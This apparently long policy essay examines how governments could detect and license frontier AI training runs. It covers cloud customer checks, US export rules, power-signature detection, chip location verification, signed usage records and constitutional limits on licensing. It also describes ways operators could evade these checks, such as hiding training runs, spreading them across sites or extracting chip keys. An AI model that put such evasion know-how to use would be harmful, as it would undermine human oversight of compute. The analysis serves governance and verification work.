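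Banking shows how customer checks and reporting rules can go wrong. Egan and Heim report that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Once banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their transactions to stay below the threshold, and Congress made that a crime. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. Checks on AI customers should cost far less, because only a few customers rent enough chips to need checking.

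Cloud companies could compare records to spot a customer who splits a project among several of them, but Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. A cloud company may also be reluctant to report a customer. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and rent computing power to it, so a report that delayed Anthropic's training would reduce both their rental income and the value of their stakes. The Bank of Boston case suggests that penalties would make companies more likely to report.

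### What the company can tell without reading customer data

A cloud company can notice a large training run without looking at the customer's code or text. *Governing Through the Cloud* sorts the information available to the company by how much it reveals about the customer's work.

| Information | What it reveals | Do cloud companies already collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| type and number of chips, hours of use | the most compute the customer could have used | yes, for billing |
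| power use, traffic between machines | whether the chips are working on one job, and what kind | yes, for maintenance |
| how busy each chip and its memory are | a closer estimate of the compute used | some do |
| code, data and settings | what the model is learning | no |

The first row gives an upper limit on the size of any single run. If all of a customer's chips together could not have reached 10^26 operations, no single run on them did. The paper estimates that a run of that size needs around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. That looks too high, since an H100's rated speed implies about 38,000 chips. An official who relied on the larger number could miss a covered run.

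A cloud company can look for signs of frontier pre-training in how its chips are used. During pre-training, tens of thousands of chips stay almost equally busy for weeks and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to or from the internet. A model serving customers is busier at some hours than others and constantly receives requests from outside. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of that stage producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

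Software trained on records from a university computing centre classified AI workloads with 95% accuracy. *Governing Through the Cloud* cautions that real data centres are more varied and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose a cloud company runs 2,000 large jobs a year, of which 20 are frontier training runs, and its software classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. The software would catch 19 of the 20 runs and wrongly flag 99 other jobs, so only about one alert in six would be correct. The company would need to ask customers what they were running and follow up the doubtful cases before it reported anyone.

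### The rule proposed in January 2024

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, proposed making some of these checks compulsory. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule On* (2024) explains that American cloud companies would have had to identify the ultimate owner of every account, American or foreign, and make sure their foreign resellers followed the rules. They would also have had to tell the department about any transaction by or for a foreigner that could result in training a large AI model useful for cyberattacks.

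Marlowe's cloud company would have learned who owned Marlowe but would not have had to report Marlowe's training run, because Marlowe is American. The reporting requirement, like the customer checks in Senate bill S. 5616, covered only foreigners.

The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and BIS does not seem to have issued a final rule. When President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, he removed the instruction to require training reports. The identity checks were based on an order he had signed in January 2021, so his administration could have finished that part of the rule.

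### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS announced an interim rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. This rule instead applies to sellers of chips and operators of foreign data centres. They need a licence if they know that a data centre outside the United States will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule.

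The limit is 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts that into 758 H100s. These would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations if they ran at 30% of their peak for 100 days. That is less than DeepSeek used for V3, and 2% of the 10^26 threshold in American state laws. A Chinese developer would therefore reach the limit long before it could attempt a frontier run. BIS decides case by case whether to grant the licence.

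Sellers must ask a foreign data centre how it screens the companies that rent from it, including who owns them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the law presumes that the seller knew about a forbidden use unless the seller clears up the doubt first. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a customer elsewhere that trains a model on behalf of a Chinese company. Data centres that already supply more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

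The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the exemption requires monthly reports to BIS. Those reports could help officials see where large clusters are growing.

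The National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing rented from data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. A Chinese company could therefore need a licensed supplier when renting computing in Malaysia but not in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have addressed this gap, since it applied to American cloud companies and their foreign customers.

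### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS may lack the power to make all of the rule, since it had long treated rented computing power as outside its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it that power. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company was the main user of a foreign data centre. If so, some rentals that companies thought were legal broke the law.

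The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license remote use of controlled items and punish violations, as it already does for exports. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, and the bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before this Congress ends.

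Congress may instead settle the matter through the AI Overwatch Act, which lawmakers have agreed to attach to the yearly defence bill. The Act includes provisions on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* relays a CNBC report that Nvidia has already told customers it will not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese firms.

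### Spotting training from its power use

If a developer owns its data centre, no cloud company can report it, but the site still needs electricity. At 3 kilowatts per chip, which is roughly what press estimates for OpenAI's next cluster imply, Marlowe's 100,000 chips would draw about 300 megawatts. A utility would notice a customer of that size, though it could not determine from the total alone whether the chips are training a model or running one.

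The pattern of a data centre's power use might show whether it is training a model. In ordinary training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to combine their results, and start again, so the site's power use rises and falls with each step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program to find this rhythm in electricity meter readings. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs at sites that claimed only to be running models. It raised false alarms 1% of the time, so if officials checked 1,000 honest sites, they would wrongly suspect about ten.

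The figures from Kimpson and colleagues matter because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said in April 2026 that no published study had given a false-alarm rate for this kind of detection.

 Real sites may be noisier than simulated ones.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator might try to hide training. Only one worked, and a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale trials, this method also required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. If that held for Marlowe, a hidden run would cost between $1.4 billion and $2.6 billion instead of $720 million.

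Measuring power use at the chip gives more detail than a site's electricity meter. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to a single Nvidia H200 and recorded its power use in five-second stretches while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished between training a model, running a model and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it. However, someone would have to install and guard such probes, whereas a site already has a meter.

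Software on a chip can also report what the chip is doing, but detailed reports may slow it down. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites one method that recognised when models were being run with 87% to 93% accuracy but added at least 1,200% to the computing time. No company would accept that on a working cluster, so the paper relies on readings that chips can supply without slowing down.

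### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location. The manufacturer could make the first entry when it sold the chip, and owners would report later transfers. Officials could then look for any group of chips large enough for a frontier training run and ask the owner how it was being used. The registry would be accurate only if the reports were, so inspectors would have to visit sites or have some way to check them remotely.

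One such way uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. Recent chips hold a secret key with which they can prove their identity. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh puzzle, the chip answers with its key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 km per second, and this one has to go there and back:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

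If a chip's answer reaches the server within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the real distance is probably under 1,000 km. If the server is in Singapore, such an answer would show that the chip is not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away.

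A slow response shows much less about a chip's location than a fast one. If the response takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes part of China, or it could be next door on a congested network. Officials would need several servers near the places where chips are supposed to be, and they would need to follow up on chips that keep responding slowly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects the method to locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

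Researchers have demonstrated location verification on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as high and estimates that it would take two to four years to set up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could add it through a firmware update, without redesigning the chip.

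Location checks are better suited to detecting smuggling than undeclared training, because a chip in a permitted country can still be part of an unreported training run. But if the checks show 100,000 chips in one small area, officials at least know where to send an inspector.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make it harder to smuggle chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Lawmakers then attached it and the AI Overwatch Act to the yearly defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to keep the Chip Security Act in the bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

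Accounts differ on how much the Act requires. A release from the House committee on China describes compulsory location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and accepts some existing business practices as security measures. Eastland describes the December text as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* quotes wording that calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. The Commerce Department would therefore have wide discretion, and a weak rule might require little more than regular inventory checks.

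The Act applies to chips sent abroad. Marlowe's chips are in the United States, so it would tell officials nothing about Marlowe.

### Nvidia's objections and its own software

Nvidia and other members of an industry group argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically possible. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling, which is hard to reconcile with the criminal cases that followed. Nvidia's objection to remote shut-off is more persuasive, since hackers might find and use any hidden means of disabling chips.

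Nvidia has since weakened its first argument by selling Fleet Intelligence, a program that does much of what the company doubted. Customers install it on their servers to monitor their chips, but it cannot switch a chip off. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia had developed software that estimates a chip's location from the chip's readings and network delays. Customers could at first decline to use it, so Jacobs doubted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do much against smuggling.

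On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence program. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program already covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia has given neither a starting date nor a method for checking locations during an audit. For comparison, OpenAI alone had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

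Under this arrangement, a company that profits from selling chips runs the system meant to catch customers who break the rules, which gives it a conflict of interest. Government audits could partly offset this conflict if officials can test the system's readings independently.

### Signed records and chips that need permission

A chip could also record its own work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters that count clock cycles or other signs of activity. The chip would sign the total with its secret key so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. In Marlowe's run, each of the 100,000 chips would record about 2.6 × 10^21 operations, and a regulator could compare the sum of these totals with Marlowe's declaration.

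The sum would not prove that Marlowe had trained one large model, because many small experiments could add up to the same number. A regulator would also need to know which chips had exchanged data. Another proposal has developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training, so that an inspector can later rerun a short stretch and check whether the result matches the saved copy. This gives much stronger evidence about a run the developer has declared, but it does not help find a secret one.

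Chips that need renewed permission would restrict computing as well as reveal it. Each chip would work for a set period and then stop or slow down unless it received a new signed code. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the company supplying the computing power issue the codes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that the issuer could withhold codes from a diverted batch of chips, which would make the chips less worth stealing.

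A government that enforced a training licence in this way would also have power over every other use of those chips, from drug research to a hospital's software. If a technical fault delayed Marlowe's codes by two days, Marlowe would pay $14.4 million for idle chips. Anyone who stole the key that signs the codes could unlock every chip that depended on it.

No leading AI chip is known to work this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that the H100's protection against reinstalling older firmware is secure enough for this, so manufacturers might have to design new chips.

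### Developers with their own chips

Identity checks work less well for Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI, which mainly use their parent companies' chips. Egan and Heim's scheme could cover such companies, and *Governing Through the Cloud* would not exempt internal use. But the companies would be reporting on themselves, and their reports would be least useful for detecting undeclared training runs. Chip sales records and electricity meter readings would be more useful for that, since others keep them.

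### Training spread over many sites

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step. This requires very fast connections, so developers put the chips in one place. In decentralised training, groups of chips at different sites work separately for many steps before combining their results. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens with computers on three continents. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP threshold. Later projects may have been much larger.

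Spreading a training run across sites makes it harder to recognise at any one of them, but does not reduce the chip-hours it uses. Somebody could still find the total by adding up the records in cloud companies' bills and chip registries. The November 2026 rule tries to do this by counting linked data centres as one, even if the links are only digital. That works when a single operator runs all the sites. If several operators in several countries ran them, their governments would have to share records, which is a matter for international agreements.

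### Older chips, tampering and privacy

Millions of advanced chips are already in use, and a rule for new chips would not change them. Firmware updates could add location checks to some of them if the owners install the updates. The problem shrinks as developers replace old hardware, but that may take years, and more efficient training lets people do more with the old chips in the meantime.

A chip's owner has physical access to it and can tamper with it using whatever time and equipment they have. A location check only shows where the chip's secret key is, so it fails if someone extracts the key. Seals, chips that lock when opened and surprise inspections all make tampering harder, but they are more likely to stop a smuggler than a government.

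Egan and Heim designed their scheme so that a cloud company would not need access to its customers' code or data. Some cloud companies sell services that make such access technically impossible. But even a record of chips and hours is sensitive. A competitor could use Marlowe's bills to work out how large Marlowe's next model was and roughly when it would be ready. A government that collects such records from every large developer would have to protect them about as carefully as the developers protect their weights.

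## What United States constitutional law allows

If Congress required a licence to train frontier AI models, a developer could ask a court to strike the law down. No American court has ruled on such a licence, because none has existed. The developer would probably rely on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. It would argue that training a language model is a form of speech and that the licence is a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs.

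Courts rarely allow prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would harm national security. According to Mark and Scher, the government can justify a ban on publication only by showing a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. It could hardly show that about a model that does not exist yet, so it would struggle to justify a ban on training if training counts as speech.

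### Whether training a model is speech

The argument that training is speech begins with computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required him to get a licence first. The State Department refused to license either the program's source code or the paper that described it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. The panel did not extend First Amendment protection to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

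The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the dispute ended without a new ruling (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The opinion binds no court, but other courts have followed its reasoning. Two other appeals courts agreed that source code can be speech, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), though the *Corley* court still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Courts therefore generally accept that source code can be speech, and that the government may sometimes restrict it because of what it does.

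Weights look less like speech than source code does. An engineer can read a training program and discuss it with colleagues, but nobody can read billions of numbers and find an idea in them. Rozenshtein compares weights to object code, because people use them mainly to make a machine do something. He also argues that an object is not speech just because people can learn from it. Taking apart a padlock may be the best way to learn how it works, he says, borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, but that does not make the padlock speech. Mark and Scher agree about weights, although they think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers write for training.

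Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that a language model's weights are data representing a large collection of texts, and that the texts are speech. Like a digital photograph, the weights are unreadable until software decodes them. The developer chooses which texts to include, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated presenting a curated collection of other people's speech as expression. Paradis concludes that laws aimed at the size or development of language models should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

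Paradis's argument is strongest for the choice of training texts. It is weaker for reinforcement learning on mathematics or software repair, which expresses no obvious point of view. He limits the argument to language models and would give a model of protein folding only the protection that scientific data normally gets.

The government could reply that a licence based on training compute does not depend on which texts the developer chose. That helps, but it may not be enough. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on paper and ink, partly because only a few large newspapers had to pay it. A developer could compare chips to ink, and a high compute threshold also affects only a few companies. But in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books. A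 licence meant to prevent break-ins and the theft of model weights seems closer to the bookshop case than to the ink tax.

### Rulings on what models produce

Limiting training would also limit what people can read from future models, so it matters whether AI output is speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, hearing a Florida lawsuit over Character.AI's chatbots, declined to treat their answers as speech at that early stage of the case. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that her conclusion is contrary to law and logic. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* argues that words conveying information are speech whether or not anyone can identify a human speaker. This view has some support in older cases, since the Supreme Court has protected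 Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court applied the First Amendment to AI output when it upheld the dismissal of a charge against Steven Anderegg for possessing AI-generated sexual images of children who do not exist. The judges considered themselves bound by a 2002 Supreme Court decision protecting such images when no real child is involved. Townhall's *This Is the Most Disgusting Federal Court Ruling of the Year* (2026) condemns the result but quotes Judge Lee's concern about where earlier cases had drawn the lines. The ruling concerned private possession of images, so it does not settle whether a government may restrict the model that made them.

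### How closely a court would examine the law

How a court classifies a law often determines whether the court upholds it. The table lists the main standards from easiest to hardest for the government to meet.

| Standard | When a court uses it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | the law does not restrict or compel speech | a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim |
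| *Zauderer* | a business must disclose plain facts about its product | the facts are uncontroversial, and the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny | the law affects commercial speech, or conduct that is partly expressive | an important aim, without restricting much more speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | the law targets speech because of its content | a compelling aim and a narrowly tailored law |

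A licensing requirement would almost certainly be upheld if a court saw training as ordinary industrial activity, and it would have a good chance under intermediate scrutiny. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein made a similar case for California's SB 1047 in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argue that the bill restricted models because of what they could do, not because of any opinion they expressed. They compare it to a ban on fires during a drought, which is constitutional even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. They would expect a court to object if officials set impossible standards or rejected developers' safety certifications without reading them. The governor vetoed SB 1047, so no court tested the argument.

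*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) also helps the government. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices gave weight to Congress's judgement about national security. But Congress was worried about a foreign government collecting Americans' data, so an American developer could argue that its case was different.

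A licence requirement for training would probably fail strict scrutiny. The government would have to show that a security law or release approval would not be enough, and the break-ins of July 2026 do not show that.

### The procedure a licence might need

Mark and Scher think a licensing system would probably survive even if models are protected speech, because courts allow some permit requirements for speech when the procedure is fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to defend a refusal, and carry the burden of proof. Three years later, it found Chicago's process too slow because it took 50 to 57 days before the city went to court. Senate bill S. 5616 would have allowed about nine months for review and appeals inside the government. A regulator bound by these film censorship rules could hardly carry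 out a thorough safety review.

Courts might apply a looser standard. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require all of these safeguards for park permits that did not depend on what people planned to say, but it did require standards clear enough for a court to check. A rule that let a regulator refuse any applicant it did not consider "safe and secure" might fail that test. Refusing Marlowe Labs, the invented company with 100,000 chips, because hired testers had copied its weights would be much easier to defend.

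### A ban on publishing weights

A ban on publishing weights is closer to the encryption cases than a licence to train is, since Bernstein and Junger both wanted to publish something. The most relevant recent ruling is *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, which concerns a state law that makes it a crime to give computer files for 3D-printing firearms to people in New Jersey who are not licensed manufacturers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, challenged the law. In February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case, holding that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company had not given enough facts to show that its files were more than that, and it had turned down a chance to add some.

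A developer of open-weight models could present better facts in court. Researchers study published weights to learn how models work, and developers often release the weights with papers that explain the training. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ghost gun ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting expressive code. A judge might still conclude that most people download weights simply to run the model.

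The Third Circuit refused in April to reconsider its ruling upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without any further sign that it is expressive. The Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). As of early December, the Court seems not to have announced whether it will hear the case. If it hears the case, its decision could determine how lower courts treat model weights.

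Rozenshtein accepts that users may have a First Amendment right to run a model, much as people have a right to play video games. But he points out that most users reach models through a company's servers and do not need the weights. A ban would therefore burden them less than it would a researcher who wants to examine the weights.

### A duty to report

Reporting duties are easier to defend than either kind of restriction. xAI, the company behind Grok, has challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. In the ruling, quoted in Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries are commercial speech because they help the public choose between models.

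The decision was only a partial win for California. Bernal used intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* standard, which is easier for the state to meet (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). He thought it too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary, and he warned that xAI might still win. At a hearing on 18 November, three Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of xAI's appeal (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

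The Ninth Circuit has been stricter when a law makes companies give opinions. It blocked one California law that required social media companies to report on topics such as hate speech and misinformation, and another that required online services to assess risks to children. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fall between requiring facts and requiring opinions. A developer mostly has to describe its own safety policies, and the Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state may require a company to disclose its existing policies. But assessing the risk of a catastrophe takes judgement, and experts disagree about that risk.

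The size of a planned training run is a plain fact. The 2023 reporting rule required companies to report such facts confidentially. Bernal's reasoning does not quite fit the rule, because confidential reports do not inform consumers. But companies have long filed confidential reports with tax and safety agencies, and a free-speech challenge would probably fail. No court ruled on that part of the 2023 rule while it was in force.

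xAI also argued that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Bernal found the claim too general, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, which adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. Courts have protected trade secrets from disclosure laws in a few cases but have given little guidance on which laws go too far, as Lawfare points out. Keeping reports confidential would reduce this risk as well.

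### Secret research and the hydrogen bomb

Requiring a licence to train AI models would not stop researchers from publishing better training methods. A government that wanted to keep those methods secret could model a law on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954. Under the Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government document.

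Physicists kept such secrets voluntarily before the government required it. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Mark and Scher cite this as a sign that secrecy can slow a rival, although the secrecy worked partly because of the German error.

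The main court test of the Act came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources and interviews. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren barred publication, partly because the Act specifically covered such information and partly because he feared that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that autumn. No appeals court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

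A similar ban on AI research would be harder to defend. Congress has passed no secrecy law for AI, and a paper on more efficient training is further from causing a disaster than a bomb design is. Mark and Scher think a court would presume that such a ban was unconstitutional. They say there are so few precedents because prosecuting a leak can reveal more secrets at trial, so officials often deal with leaks privately. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a page presenting the same research, includes a note that the analysis is a starting point.

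### What a president could do without a new law

A president who wanted to stop a training run immediately would need an existing law that authorized the order. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power.

The Defense Production Act, the basis of the 2023 reporting rule, also lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other orders and allocate scarce materials for national defence. A president could perhaps use it to direct Marlowe's chips to military work, which would delay the company's training run. But Congress wrote the Act to help the government obtain goods, and using it to prevent a company from making something would be new. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

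The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, once he declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. President Trump relied on it for his 2021 order on identity checks by cloud companies. It would be little use against Marlowe if the company, its investors and its cloud supplier were all American. The law also exempts the exchange of information and informational materials, which led judges to block restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Developers could argue that published weights are exempt too.

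Export law gives the president more practical power, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. The 2018 export law exempts the Commerce Department from most of the usual rules on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them, so a company has fewer grounds to sue. However, the law regulates exports and what Americans do to help certain foreign military and weapons programmes. It does not mention training, and extending it to a training run by American staff on American chips would likely be challenged in court.

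### Limits on what agencies can decide

The major questions doctrine would be an obstacle to using these older laws to create a general licence to train. The doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could license AI models.

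The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling in *Learning Resources v. Trump* supports the same conclusion. The Court held that the 1977 emergency law does not let the president impose tariffs, although it lets him "regulate" imports. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine. The government would probably defend an AI order on national security grounds, and it is less certain how the doctrine applies to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case, has argued that courts should not use the doctrine in national security cases.

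In ordinary disputes about what a law means, judges now decide for themselves. For 40 years, they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). If a cloud company challenged the November 2026 rule on rented chips, for example, a court would not have to accept the Commerce Department's view that its export powers already covered such rentals.

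Congress can still give an agency discretion if it does so explicitly. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that a law may leave decisions to an agency as long as it sets out a principle to guide them. That makes it easier to defend a bill that lets officials update a compute threshold. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further by letting a new department define "advanced" AI, and a court might ask what in the law limits that definition.

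## International agreements on who may train

A licensing law that survived every court challenge could still fail, because it would bind only developers within the government's reach. If the United States refused a licence to Marlowe Labs, the invented company with 100,000 chips, Marlowe might move the training run abroad, or a foreign competitor might train a similar model. Some researchers therefore propose international agreements on who may train frontier models, but none exists yet.

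### Why one country's limits may not be enough

Marlowe could not move quickly, because it would need a foreign site with about 300 megawatts of power and, in many countries, an American export licence for its chips. But the November 2026 export rule exempts companies with American headquarters from its new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, so Marlowe could move to one of those. However, on 20 November President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Congress could also apply a training law to American companies wherever they train, as it already does with its ban on bribing foreign officials.

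Foreign competitors are a bigger problem for a national pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses based on 2025 models, and Epoch AI's more recent estimate of a four-month lag for open-weight models suggests that competitors would catch up with the United States even sooner.

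This argument is stronger against relying on one country to delay a dangerous ability than against national rules with other aims. For example, an American security law could have made the break-in at Hugging Face less likely whatever Chinese developers were doing, because the agents were running at an American company.

### Three designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries whose governments supervise AI properly. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes letting a single international project build advanced AI and banning everyone else from doing so. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full draft treaty that would stop nearly all large training runs. The institute is a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies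 build it with current methods.

| | Certified countries | Single joint project | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may train | companies in certified countries, under national rules | only the project, for advanced AI | nobody above 10^24 FLOP, apart from exceptions |
| Who inspects | an international body checks governments, which check companies | member states enforce the ban at home | American and Chinese inspectors, and a shared technical body |
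| What they count | whether a country's rules and enforcement meet the standard | attempts to train advanced AI outside the project | training compute and clusters of chips |
| How they punish a breach | loss of certification, then limits on trade | left largely open | sanctions, then action to disrupt the work |

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues model their proposal on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits governments, not individual airlines. If the United States finds that another country supervises its airlines badly, it can stop those airlines from adding flights to American cities, which gives that country's government a reason to improve its supervision.

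An International AI Organization would do the same for AI. Members could refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if AI was used to make them, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Certification could require members to apply both rules, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified neighbour might lose its own certificate.

The chip rule seems practical because few companies make advanced chips. The import rule would be much harder to apply. Programmers in most industries now use AI, so applying the rule strictly might block nearly everything an uncertified country sells, while applying it leniently would block almost nothing. The import rule would also work better against a small country than against the United States or China, since few governments could afford to stop buying from either.

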